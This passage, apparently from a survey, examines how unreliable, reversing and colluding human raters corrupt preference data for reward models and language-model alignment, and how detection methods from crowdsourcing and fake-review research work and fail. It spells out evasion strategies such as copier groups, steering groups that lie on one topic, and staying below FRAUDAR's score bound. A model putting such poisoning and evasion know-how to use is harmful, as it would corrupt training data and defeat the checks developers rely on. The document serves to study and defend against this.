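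The benefit was clearer when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data, until spammers made up 44% of the raters. The simulations covered random clickers, raters who favoured one side of the screen, reversers, and a mixture of all three. BoRaEM and two other signed methods did best, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model lost much of its accuracy. But in a simulation with no reversers and few labels per rater, Bradley–Terry did better, because it has fewer quantities to estimate. That matters for a project like HelpSteer3, whose annotators supplied only about 25 labels each.

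BoRaEM scores a fixed list of items, whereas RLHF needs a reward model that can score new ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tests TriTrust-PBRL on simulated robots. This method learns a neural reward model and a signed reliability for each rater at the same time. In the main experiments, three of the four simulated raters were reliable and the fourth was a reverser. Each labelled different pairs of robot movements. With TriTrust-PBRL, the robot swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts. With PEBBLE, which trusts all raters equally, the success rate stayed near zero.

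A rater who consistently reverses their labels can help a method that estimates each rater's reliability, because reversed labels are as informative as honest ones once the method flips them. On a walking task with five raters and 500 comparisons, replacing one random rater with a reverser raised the robot's score from 263 to 533. The replacement also helped at low budgets in two of the three other mixtures that Hosseini and colleagues could compare.

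The other two methods train language models. RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, uses the same mixture as Crowd-BT, but the language model itself supplies the probability p that the chosen response is better. If the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives the chosen response only a 20% chance of being better. If the label came from a rater with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.69 and training still moves the model mostly towards the rater's choice. If the rater's reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and training moves the model mostly towards the response the rater rejected. Each rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels. RE-PO therefore measures each rater's agreement with the model, which has learned from all the raters.

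Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with DPO on MultiPref, a dataset that links each label to one of 227 raters. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Their largest gain, seven points, came from a dataset that doesn't link labels to raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person. That result supports discounting suspicious labels, but it can't show whether telling raters apart helps. They also made two copies of a dataset to represent two raters and added synthetic noise to one. RE-PO's estimates closely followed each rater's true reliability.

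In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (ICML 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues return to Dawid and Skene's method. For each rater, they estimate a three-by-three table of how often the rater reports "first response", "second response" or "tie" when each is the true answer. They then train on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to comparisons where reliable raters agree. In their main setting, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5.

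On MultiPref, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% with ordinary DPO to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8%. Part of the improvement may come from dropping ambiguous data, because the method classified 29% of comparisons as ties and discarded them, compared with 12% under simple voting. Huang and colleagues also found that the raters with the lowest scores had mostly labelled very few items, so a low score often reflected too little evidence rather than bad work. Their second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify raters. They used each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in, so a single "rater" could be many people.

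Huang and colleagues did not simulate an adversary, and none of the other three papers tested raters who coordinated their answers. These experiments are good evidence that reliability weights help with noise and with raters who consistently reverse their answers, but they provide little evidence about colluding raters.

### When most raters reverse

In the signed formula, only the product β(r_w − r_l) affects the probability of a label. Changing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves this product the same, so the reversed solution fits the data exactly as well as the original, and collecting more labels can't show which is right. One solution treats the honest raters as reliable and gives better responses higher scores, while the other treats the honest raters as reversers and gives better responses lower scores.

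The method has to break the tie with an outside assumption, usually that most raters are reliable. TriTrust-PBRL builds this in by initially assigning every rater the same trust and every robot movement a score of zero, so the first training step amounts to an unweighted vote. Once the scores start to follow the majority, raters who agree with them gain trust and raters who disagree lose it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested several mixtures of raters, running each 200 times. The method found the right direction every time with three reliable raters and one reverser, and never with one reliable rater and three reversers. They then tried every possible mixture of reliable, random and reversing raters in a group of ten. The method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversers, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal. Random raters hardly affected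 the result.

The starting point also matters when most raters are honest. When the reward model began with large random scores, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one reverser. The method first trusted the raters who happened to agree with the random scores, and training then reinforced the mistake.

A few known-answer questions would settle the overall direction, and Crowd-BT already uses some to set its initial reliabilities. But they wouldn't protect honest raters in the minority. If a rater consistently prefers what most people reject, a signed method may give them a negative β and count each of their votes as a vote for the majority's view, which is worse than ignoring them. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that negative trust is appropriate only when the raters share a common objective.

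### Three copiers among eight raters

Copiers can defeat these methods even when they are a minority. Suppose eight raters label the same items. Five are honest, make independent errors and are right 70% of the time. The other three are copiers who pick one random answer for each item and all submit it.

Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of items. An honest rater and a copier agree half the time, and two copiers always agree. An honest rater's average agreement with the other seven is therefore

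(4 × 0.58 + 3 × 0.50) / 7 = 55%

and a copier's is

(2 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.50) / 7 = 64%

| Rater | Agreement with an honest rater | Agreement with another bad rater | Average agreement with the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| Copier | 50% | 100% | 64% |
| Random clicker, if the three bad raters worked separately | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the three raters had answered separately, their low agreement would have shown that they were unreliable. Because they copied, they look more reliable than the honest raters, even though their answers are no more accurate than coin tosses.

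Dawid and Skene's method makes this worse. Suppose it starts from the majority vote and breaks ties at random. The copiers agree with the majority on 82% of items, partly because their three votes often decide it, while an honest rater agrees with it on 64%. The method weights each vote by the logarithm of the rater's estimated odds of being right, so each copier gets a weight of 1.50 and each honest rater gets 0.59. The three copiers together have a weight of 4.5, while all five honest raters have 2.95. From then on, the method's most probable answer matches the copiers' answer on every item, even when all five honest raters agree on a different one.

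The copiers' estimated accuracy now approaches 100%, and the honest raters' falls to about 50%. The method's inferred answers are right only 50% of the time, compared with 67% for a majority vote of all eight raters and 84% for a majority vote of the five honest raters alone. Labelling more items wouldn't help, because the method assumes that raters are independent, and under that assumption the copiers' random answers are the only hidden "truth" that could explain why those three raters always agree.

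More honest raters on each item would help, but their average agreement would not exceed that of the three copiers until there were 14 of them. Even HelpSteer3 has at most five labels per item.

The example assumes that the copiers rate the same items. If a platform assigns work at random from a pool of thousands, three accounts will rarely do so. But a method that learns scores can credit raters for following a shared rule as well as for giving the same answers. If a group always chooses the longer response, the reward model can learn that rule from their labels, and their choices will then agree with its scores. Raters who use a chatbot may have a similar advantage under RE-PO, because it uses a language model's judgments to determine their reliability, and their answers will tend to agree with those judgments.

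### One score for all topics

A steering group that answers honestly on most topics can also keep a good score. Suppose that honest raters are right 70% of the time, and that members of the group match them except on a topic that makes up 5% of the work, where they always pick the worse response. Their overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0 = 66.5%

With 400 labels per rater, chance moves a measured accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points either way, so a difference of 3.5 points is easy to miss. Even if the method measured the difference perfectly, each member would keep 81% of an honest rater's voting weight, including on the topic where they are always wrong.

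TriTrust-PBRL has the same weakness. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed labels with a probability of 25% or 50%, the method gave that rater a trust value near zero or slightly above it, rather than a negative one. A group that lies on 5% of its work would look much more like honest raters.

Estimating a separate reliability for each topic may not solve the problem, because each rater would have few labels on this topic and the method would again have to decide which side was reversing. If the group had a majority on the topic, the method could conclude that the honest raters were the reversers. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Czempin and colleagues (2025), that lets reliability vary with context. It assumes that nobody is adversarial and uses trusted data to choose between versions of the model.

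### When raters choose their items

Colluders have the most influence when they can choose their own tasks, which is also when the mathematical guarantees are weakest. Shejole and colleagues' proof assumes that the rater and the two items in each comparison are chosen uniformly at random. It also requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. For the face dataset, that product is about 37 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons in the dataset. BoRaEM may still work with less data, as it did in the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

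A small group of raters that concentrates on one topic can supply most of its labels. The scores of those items would then come mostly from the group, so its members would agree with the scores and look reliable. If they labelled nothing else, their reliability could not be checked against their labels on other topics.

Estimates of reliability from agreement also depend on topics sharing raters. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine all the scores and reliabilities, apart from the overall direction and scale, but only if chains of shared comparisons connect all the items and raters. If the people who rate one topic never rate any other, they alone determine the direction of the scores on that topic.

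### Methods that allow any strategy

Some researchers don't assume that bad raters behave in a particular way. In *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman penalize raters for disagreement and remove those with the highest total penalties before combining the labels. In the "soft" version, the raters on each side of a disputed item split one penalty point equally. If one rater disagrees with seven others, that rater gets a full point and the others get one-seventh of a point each.

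In the eight-rater example, this would penalize honest raters more than copiers. A copier always shares the point with at least two others and gets an average of 0.20 per disputed item, compared with 0.28 for an honest rater. The "hard" version, which is meant for colluders, gives the whole point to one person from each side, chosen to spread the points as evenly as possible across the workforce. This removes the copiers' advantage, but all eight raters in the example could end up with about the same total, so it wouldn't identify the copiers either.

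Jagabathula and colleagues tested their filters on 100 simulated workers, about 30 of whom were adversaries, by removing the 15 workers with the highest penalties. When the adversaries always answered wrongly but did relatively little work, 92.5% of the removed workers were adversaries, but this fell to 59.4% when the adversaries did a lot of the work. Removing adversaries could also make an EM method less accurate, because it had been flipping their wrong answers and using them as evidence. On real datasets, the hard version of the filter improved majority voting by an average of 2.5% and EM by 3%. These gains are probably optimistic, because the researchers reported the best result from removing up to ten workers, and a developer without the true answers wouldn't know how many to remove.

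They also proved a limit on any method that uses only the labels. Suppose there are k colluders, and at most k honest raters have labelled a particular set of items. Each colluder can label the same items as one of those honest raters and give the opposite answers. The two groups then differ only in their answers, and the labels don't show which group is honest. In the worst case, any such method will get at least half of those items wrong. A group with 40 accounts could do this on any topic that at most 40 honest people had labelled, if it knew or could guess their answers.

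The hard version does limit how many items colluders can corrupt. The limit is useful if colluders are few and many honest raters share the work evenly. But the proof also assumes that honest raters never make mistakes, and people comparing chatbot responses often do.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, allow honest raters to make mistakes. Given enough data, their algorithm can accurately estimate the workers' error probabilities even when almost half the workers collude perfectly and vary their error rates from item to item. This would cover three copiers among eight raters. However, according to Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, the guarantee holds only if all or most of the workers label all or most of the items. Preference datasets have far less overlap than this.

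Ma and Olshevsky's own method needs less overlap. For questions with two answers, they define a rater's skill as s = 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy. A random clicker has a skill of 0 and a perfect rater has 1. If two raters make independent errors, their rate of agreement satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = s_i × s_j

In a table of these numbers for every pair of raters, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so the table has rank one. Colluders distort the entries in their own rows and columns, but they can't change how often two honest raters agree. The algorithm estimates each rater's skill from their agreement with every other rater, discards the most extreme estimates, averages the rest and repeats.

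In the eight-rater example, honest raters have a skill of 0.4, and the table's entry for two honest raters is 0.16. Suppose the algorithm is close to the solution and is estimating one honest rater's skill. Comparing this rater with each of the four other honest raters gives an estimate of 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. Comparing the rater with each of the three copiers gives 0, because copiers agree with honest raters only 50% of the time. If the algorithm discards the three highest and three lowest estimates, the remaining one is 0.4, which is correct.

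The guarantee is stricter than this example suggests because it has to hold for any misbehaviour and any starting point. It wouldn't cover three colluders among eight. For a very large workforce with randomly arranged overlaps, Ma and Olshevsky calculate that the method can tolerate about 16% colluders. The method often did better in practice. When they added corrupted workers to 17 real datasets, it made the fewest errors on 16. On some of the larger datasets, it could handle corruption of about half the workers. Without added corruption, other methods were sometimes better.

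The signs are ambiguous here too, because two negative skills have the same product as two positive ones. The method first estimates the size of each skill and then works out the signs.

Pairs of raters also need to share enough items for the platform to measure their agreement. For two honest raters who are 70% accurate, it would take about 156 shared items to distinguish the entry of 0.16 clearly from zero, roughly six times as many as HelpSteer3's annotators labelled on average. A platform could solve this by assigning the same large batches to randomly chosen pairs of people, but it would have to design the assignments for this method from the start.

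It can't do that where people choose what to rate, as on review sites. Ma and Olshevsky suggest that such sites could ask users to rate some randomly chosen items too, which would create more overlap between honest users and colluders. But colluders could rate those extra items honestly. Because the method gives each rater a single skill level for all items, their honest ratings on the random items would help hide their dishonest ratings on the items they chose.

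## Detecting copying and coordination in the labels

In the eight-rater example, the copiers' perfect agreement made them look accurate, but it could have been used to identify them, because the honest raters agreed with each other on only 58% of items. Several methods test for this kind of excess agreement. They work best when a small number of raters have all labelled the same items, which is rarely true of preference data.

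### Agreement that accuracy can't explain

If two raters have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, the probability that they agree on a two-way question is

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two raters who agree far more often than expected deserve a closer look. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that independent sources rarely give the same false answer, so shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

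Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, give a formula for this. They study websites that copy facts from each other, but the same reasoning applies to raters. Suppose that a copier copies a share s of their answers and works out the rest alone. If both raters have accuracy a and there are only two options, each item they share multiplies the odds of copying by

- 1 − s + s/a if both are right
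- 1 − s + s/(1 − a) if both are wrong
- 1 − s if they disagree

Suppose there are two pairs of raters, each pair shares 20 items and agrees on 18 of them, and s = 0.8, the value from Li and colleagues' example.

| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Expected agreements if independent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters, each 95% accurate | 18 | 0 | 2 | 18.1 | 12 to 1 against copying |
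| Two weak raters, each 65% accurate | 12 | 6 | 2 | 10.9 | About 700 to 1 for copying |

The careful raters agree with each other because they are usually right, but the weak raters agree far more often than their accuracy predicts. Most of the evidence of copying or coordination comes from the six mistakes the weak raters share.

Nobody knows at first which answers are right, so Li and colleagues repeatedly estimate the right answers, each source's accuracy and the probability of copying in turn. In their example, ten sources list the capitals of US states. In the first round, the method gives New York City an 84% chance of being the capital of New York State, because three sources list it and some of them copied. By the fifth round, it gives Albany a 94% chance.

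Shared mistakes in preference labels are weaker evidence of copying than shared factual errors, because a comparison has only one wrong answer. For the weak raters, each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 2.5. With 50 possible wrong answers, it would multiply them by about 114. When a comparison has no right answer, the nearest equivalent is a shared unusual choice, such as both raters picking a response that most people reject.

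Copying from a good rater is also hard to detect. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when the copied source makes few mistakes.

### Groups that copy with a little noise

Confirmed cases of collusion are rare in this research, but *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) includes some. In its data, which came from an e-commerce organisation, 123 people rated 20 products on a scale from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of them later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of 2 to 11 members.

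The colluders copied ratings within their groups and changed some of them, presumably to avoid detection. For example, one colluder rated five products 4, 9, 3, 3 and 5, and another member of the same group rated them 6, 8, 3, 2 and 5.

The detection method takes a table of every rater's ratings and has three steps:

1. Subtract each product's average rating, so that two people don't look alike merely because both gave a popular product a high score.
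2. For every pair of raters, calculate the cosine similarity of what remains. This is 1 if their departures from the average follow the same pattern, and about 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Flag every pair with a similarity above 0.85, and join the flagged pairs into groups.

On the real data, the method classified 93.5% of people correctly. It found 94.7% of the colluders, and 85.7% of the people it flagged were colluders. That works out to about six flagged people who hadn't admitted to colluding, though KhudaBukhsh and colleagues suggest that some of them may have done so.

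They then counted each detected group as one rater, using the average of its members' ratings. Before this correction, collusion had moved the average rating by at least 5.3% on half the products, and by as much as 17.9% on one. Afterwards the median shift was 0.7% and the largest was 2.9%.

The method suits groups that copy nearly all their answers. A steering group that voted together on 5% of comparisons and otherwise answered independently would have a similarity of only about 0.1. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues warn that the method may flag people with very similar tastes, and may do worse on tasks with right answers, where good raters naturally agree.

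### Estimating collusion pair by pair

The method in Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, allows for raters who collude only some of the time. It needs only a table of labels, which may have gaps. Each pair of raters has a probability H of colluding on any item they share. When they collude, they give the same label. Otherwise each answers with their usual accuracy. If e is the rate at which they would agree independently, then

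P(agree) = H + (1 − H)e

If two raters would agree on 58% of items without colluding (e = 0.58) but actually agree on 79%, then H = (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5, so they seem to collude on half the items.

The raters' accuracies and the true labels are unknown, so the method estimates them together with H. It searches for the values that make the observed labels most probable, but subtracts a penalty for every H above zero. The penalty is larger for pairs whose first estimate of H was small, and it pushes many of these estimates to exactly zero. Without it, almost any pair that agreed slightly too often would appear to be copying or coordinating. In its last step, the method infers the true labels, giving less weight to matching answers from pairs with a high H.

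Song and colleagues prove that the method identifies exactly the right pairs, given enough shared items and a correct model of honest raters. In simulations, ten workers labelled every item, and honest workers were right 70% of the time. When five workers always submitted one shared random answer, majority voting and ordinary reliability estimates were right only about half the time. The new method exceeded 80% when there were many items. It failed when the five colluders gave the wrong answer every time, because it starts by assuming that most workers are honest. Song and colleagues note that known-answer questions would easily expose such a group.

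The results on real data are harder to believe. Song and colleagues tried three models of how an honest worker behaves, and the number of pairs the method flagged depended heavily on which model they used.

| Dataset | Pairs of workers | Flagged if all workers have the same accuracy | Flagged if each worker has one accuracy | Flagged if accuracy also depends on the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
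| Two species of bird | 741 | 446 | 305 | 0 |
| Ducks and other birds | 1,310 | 967 | 1,300 | 301 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,005 | 494 | 740 | 445 |
| Relevance of documents | 688 | 326 | 227 | 198 |

Nobody knows how many of these workers colluded, but it is very unlikely that 1,300 of 1,310 pairs did. The photos in that dataset included geese and grebes, which honest people could easily mistake for ducks. A model that assumes such mistakes are independent will classify them as collusion.

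Differences in difficulty can have the same effect. Suppose two honest raters are each right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% of the time on hard ones, and half the items are easy. Each is 75% accurate overall, so the basic test expects them to agree on 62.5% of items. They actually agree on 70.5%, without any contact. More data would make this excess look more significant, so a platform that collected enough labels would end up accusing every honest pair. Real crowd workers also agree more on clear items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), two labels that workers recruited in the United States gave the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ for the texts that AI models disagreed about most than for those the models disagreed about least.

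Extra information can help or harm, depending on the model. When Song and colleagues gave the method the true share of bird photos that contained ducks, its accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.3% with the most flexible model, but fell from 57.5% to 41.3% with the model that assigns each worker a single accuracy.

They also applied the method to the product ratings from KhudaBukhsh and colleagues. The two most flexible models identified the groups that had admitted to colluding fairly clearly, but also made some false detections.

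### Finding the honest raters' pattern

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) looks for a group of raters whose agreement matches what would be expected of honest people, rather than for suspicious pairs. The only input is a table of how often each pair of raters agrees.

If honest raters err independently, each one can be described by the probability of giving each answer for each possible truth. With K answer options, that makes K² numbers per rater, or four for a two-way preference. These numbers determine how often two honest raters agree, so the honest raters' columns in the table all lie in a subspace of at most K² dimensions, however many raters there are. Colluders' columns generally don't, because these numbers alone don't determine how often colluders agree with each other.

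The method first separates this simple structure from random irregularities in the table. It then approximates each rater's column by combining a few of the others. Columns from the same subspace approximate each other well, so the method can divide the raters into two groups. It treats as honest either the larger group or the one that contains a rater the platform already trusts. Finally, it condenses the other group's labels into a single extra rater.

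Traganitis and Giannakis tested this on simulated data with 60 raters and 5,000 items. Each rater labelled about a fifth of the items, so two raters shared about 200. The adversaries gave the same wrong answer on the items they wanted to corrupt. In one version they answered everything else perfectly, and the method detected them almost without error. In the other they imitated honest raters on everything else, and the method worked well when there were many adversaries or they corrupted a lot of items. When they corrupted only a few items, the method put everyone in one group and detected no adversaries.

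A steering group that lies about one topic fits that last case. On six real datasets with simulated adversaries added, the method usually produced more accurate labels than competing methods, including Ma and Olshevsky's. But on some datasets it did noticeably worse when adversaries made up only 10% of the raters, a more plausible share than 50%.

*Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler method, which finds workers with identical answers, removes those answers and recalculates the results. If this sharply changes how much workers vary in their agreement with the results, the method treats the repeated answers as collusion. In the paper's example, three of five workers give identical answers to ten questions, and removing those answers raises the accuracy of the majority vote from 60% to 80%.

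Chen and colleagues found 21 groups of repeated answers in a real dataset of website classifications and labelled 11 of them as suspicious. They had no confessions from workers to check this against, and each worker in the dataset answered only about 12 questions. The test isn't designed to detect copying that leaves the results unchanged, and colluders could avoid detection by altering a few answers.

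### When the shared source is a chatbot

All these methods would also flag honest or lazy raters who had never met but used the same chatbot. To recognise such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose that the platform have a chatbot label the items, then check how much two raters agree beyond what the chatbot's answers explain.

Suppose the chatbot and the honest raters are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Among items where the chatbot picked the first response, two honest raters will give the same answer to the same item 58% of the time. One rater's answer to one of these items will match the other's answer to a different one 51% of the time. The 7-point gap shows that the raters noticed something about the individual items that the chatbot's answer didn't contain. Two raters who copied this chatbot would match 100% of the time in both cases, leaving no gap.

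A gap of 7 points is small, so measuring it reliably would take a few hundred items per rater. The method also needs at least two raters per item and a chatbot similar to the one the raters used. Zhang and colleagues tested its assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels, using five types of language model. They concluded that the method could detect people who sometimes copy a chatbot or click at random. Detecting people who form their own opinion and then strategically mix it with the chatbot's might require many trusted answers.

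A platform that supplies its own AI assistant can detect copying more easily because it knows exactly what the assistant suggested. Such suggestions also distorted evaluation in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, where a model's measured performance on some labels rose by as much as 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the labels came from people who had seen AI suggestions. But conditioning on a chatbot's answers does not expose colluders who privately agree on their own answers, because the platform has no copy of those answers.

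Recent research on AI judges focuses more on correcting for dependence than on identifying the judges responsible for it. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when given each judge's exact accuracy, and modelling the dependence between the two similar judges corrects the error. *JABER* (2026) treats agreement between judges as the result of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. These ideas could also be useful for human raters, but dependence is much easier to measure between AI judges because each can label thousands of items on request.

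### Fifty million pairs

A workforce of 10,000 raters contains about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999/2). Even a test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in 10,000 would flag about 5,000 innocent pairs. Each rater belongs to 9,999 pairs, so each would be wrongly flagged about once on average. If the false alarms were independent, about 63% of the workforce would be wrongly flagged at least once.

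Evidence that looks strong for one pair can be weak when there are this many raters to compare. The labels from the two weak raters in the earlier table were 700 times more likely if the raters were copying than if they weren't. But if only one pair in 100,000 colluded, the chance that this pair did would be less than 1%.

A stricter threshold requires more shared items. To expect only one false alarm among 50 million pairs of raters with 70% accuracy, the platform would have to ignore any evidence weaker than 33 agreements in a row. At that threshold, if two raters copied on only half their items, the platform would need roughly 160 shared items for an even chance of detecting them. HelpSteer3's annotators supplied about 25 labels each. If the project had assigned four of them at random to every comparison, about 1% of pairs of annotators would have shared at least one item. When each comparison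 has one label, no pair shares any items, and the platform cannot run any of the tests in this section.

Computing time is less of a problem. Li and colleagues made copy detection 100 to 1,000 times faster by starting with the most suspicious shared answers and skipping pairs that had little in common. Their software could process thousands of sources in seconds.

Looking for groups instead of pairs would reduce false alarms. With the same error rate of one in 10,000, the expected number of innocent trios in which all three pairs are flagged is about 0.17, again assuming independent false alarms. A person with 40 accounts that all gave the same answers would produce 780 linked pairs, which should stand out if the accounts rated enough of the same items. But honest raters with correlated errors or shared values can form clusters too, so a large cluster isn't proof of collusion.

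Members of a steering group also don't need to label the same items. If they agree to vote against every response that criticises a certain company, each can apply that rule to different comparisons. A developer could look for raters who all depart from the reward model's predictions in the same direction on that topic, but raters who sincerely like the company would show the same pattern.

### The cost of removing raters

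Removing the wrong people changes the data in a consistent direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show how much this can matter, although they filtered raters for inconsistency, not collusion. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings.

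The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect of that filter. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues used only the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. These add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the published figure may combine the two. If so, keeping only the consistent raters still changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

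This filter would make the resulting model's standards stricter, even if a developer meant only to remove noise. Whether stricter standards would produce a better reward model is unknown.

A collusion filter could have a larger effect on a particular topic because it is designed to remove raters who agree with each other. If 40 members of a religious minority shared an unusual view and the filter misclassified them as a copying group, removing them could eliminate that view from the data. Counting them as one rater, as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues do with detected groups, would leave them with one-fortieth of their influence. That correction is right if one person controls all 40 accounts, but it would be seriously unfair to 40 real people. Before removing or merging raters, a developer should look for evidence outside the labels, such as when the accounts were active and whether they have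 the same owner.

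## Fake-review groups, Sybil accounts and limits on influence

People sell fake reviews, likes and followers in bulk, so review sites and social networks have long needed evidence about accounts as well as the opinions they post. Researchers study which accounts act on the same targets, when they act and who controls them.

### Reviewers who keep turning up together

A fake review can look exactly like a real one, so Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, looked for groups of people who had reviewed several of the same products. They used 109,518 Amazon reviews by 53,469 reviewers, about two each. Their software searched for every group of two or more reviewers who had all reviewed at least three of the same products, and found 7,052.

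In one group, three people each reviewed the same three software products and nothing else. All nine reviews gave five stars, came early in each product's life and appeared within four days of each other. The texts weren't alike, and five of them had received only "helpful" votes, so each reviewer would have seemed genuine if judged alone.

Many of the candidate groups could be innocent, because popular products bring strangers together. Plenty of people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore score each group on several signs of coordination, including:

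- Time window: 1 − d/τ, where d is the time between the group's first and last review of a product and τ is a cut-off. Beyond the cut-off the score is 0.
- Deviation: the gap between the group's average rating and everyone else's, divided by 4, the largest possible gap on a five-star scale.

With a cut-off of 30 days, a gap of four days would score 0.87. A group's overall score is its highest score on any product, so it can't hide one suspicious burst among many ordinary reviews. The final ranking also uses overlaps between groups, since a group that shares members with a fake one is more likely to be fake.

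To test the method, eight employees of two online shops independently judged 2,431 of the groups. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they had all received the same list of warning signs, and no reviewer had confessed to writing fake reviews. Their agreement shows that experts can recognise suspicious groups, but it doesn't confirm that those groups were fake.

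For *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues observed which Amazon sellers were buying reviews, so they could check their method against known buyers. When they linked products that shared reviewers, the products with bought reviews formed tight clusters, because sellers were hiring from the same marketplaces and the same people were reviewing one client's product after another. Software could identify many of the buyers from these clusters alone, without using known buyers as examples. A seller can easily ask for better-written reviews, but finding reviewers who have never worked for another buyer is harder.

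### Acting at the same time

Accounts that share targets are much more suspicious when their timing also matches. Facebook used this pattern against bought "likes" with CopyCatch, a method that Alex Beutel and colleagues described in 2013. CopyCatch looks for a group of accounts that like the same pages, with the group's likes for each page falling within a short period. The periods for different pages can be far apart, such as March for one page and June for the next.

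Suppose two strangers like the same three pages during a year, on dates that are independent and evenly spread. The chance that their likes fall within a day of each other on all three pages is about (2/365)³, or one in six million. The true chance is higher because news and advertising send many honest people to a page at once. Still, three such coincidences are much better evidence of collusion than three shared pages alone.

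Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long on a big network. CopyCatch instead starts from a guess and alternates between choosing the accounts that fit the current pages and times, and adjusting the pages and times to fit those accounts. This works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to find a group designed to escape it.

SynchroTrap, which Qiang Cao and colleagues published in 2014, gives pairs of accounts a similarity score. The score is the number of actions both accounts took on the same target at about the same time, divided by the number of different actions either took. The method then groups high-scoring pairs into clusters. The target can be an IP address, so the method can also find accounts that log in from the same address at about the same time. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found 1,156 large campaigns involving more than two million malicious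 accounts.

### Normal activity as camouflage

An account can hide its paid work among ordinary reviews. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that such camouflage can't lower. In its simplest form, the score of a set S of accounts and products is

g(S) = links inside S / (accounts in S + products in S)

where a link means that an account has reviewed a product. If 40 accounts all review the same 100 products, the score is 4,000/140 = 28.6. Suppose each account then adds 1,000 reviews of other products. Only 9% of its reviews now concern the paying customers, so a method that looks for isolated groups could miss it. But the added links lie outside the set, and the score is still 28.6.

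FRAUDAR finds a high-scoring set by starting with every account and product. At each step it removes the account or product whose removal leaves the highest score, and it then returns the highest-scoring set it passed through. Hooi and colleagues prove that the returned set scores at least half as much as the best possible one. In the example, the returned set must score at least 14.3. If no set with only honest accounts reaches 14.3, the returned set must contain at least one of the colluding accounts, whatever else they have reviewed.

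That limits how much a group can do, but a careful group can stay below the limit. If the 40 accounts reviewed only 20 products together, they would score 13.3 and the guarantee might not apply. Even when it does apply, the method may miss some members of the group or flag some honest accounts.

In a 2009 Twitter network with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of the possible follows existed. Most of the accounts had tweets showing that they used services for gaining followers, compared with almost none in two control groups. Twitter had not caught them in the seven years since the data was collected.

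### When the platform hands out the work

Open voting on AI responses resembles product reviews because accounts choose their targets. Users write their own prompts, so they usually don't vote on identical items, but a developer could group the prompts by topic and treat each topic as a product. FRAUDAR allows weighted links, so each link's weight could be the number of votes an account has cast on a topic. Twenty accounts that each cast ten votes about the same invented animal would then score 200/21 = 9.5, while ten thousand people who each voted once about recipes would score about 1.

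Honest people may also focus on one subject. A nurse may ask about medicines every day, and twenty nurses might produce the same score as the campaign. On Arena, voters can't choose which models appear, but an account that rigs the ranking by voting only for one model would leave a similarly lopsided record.

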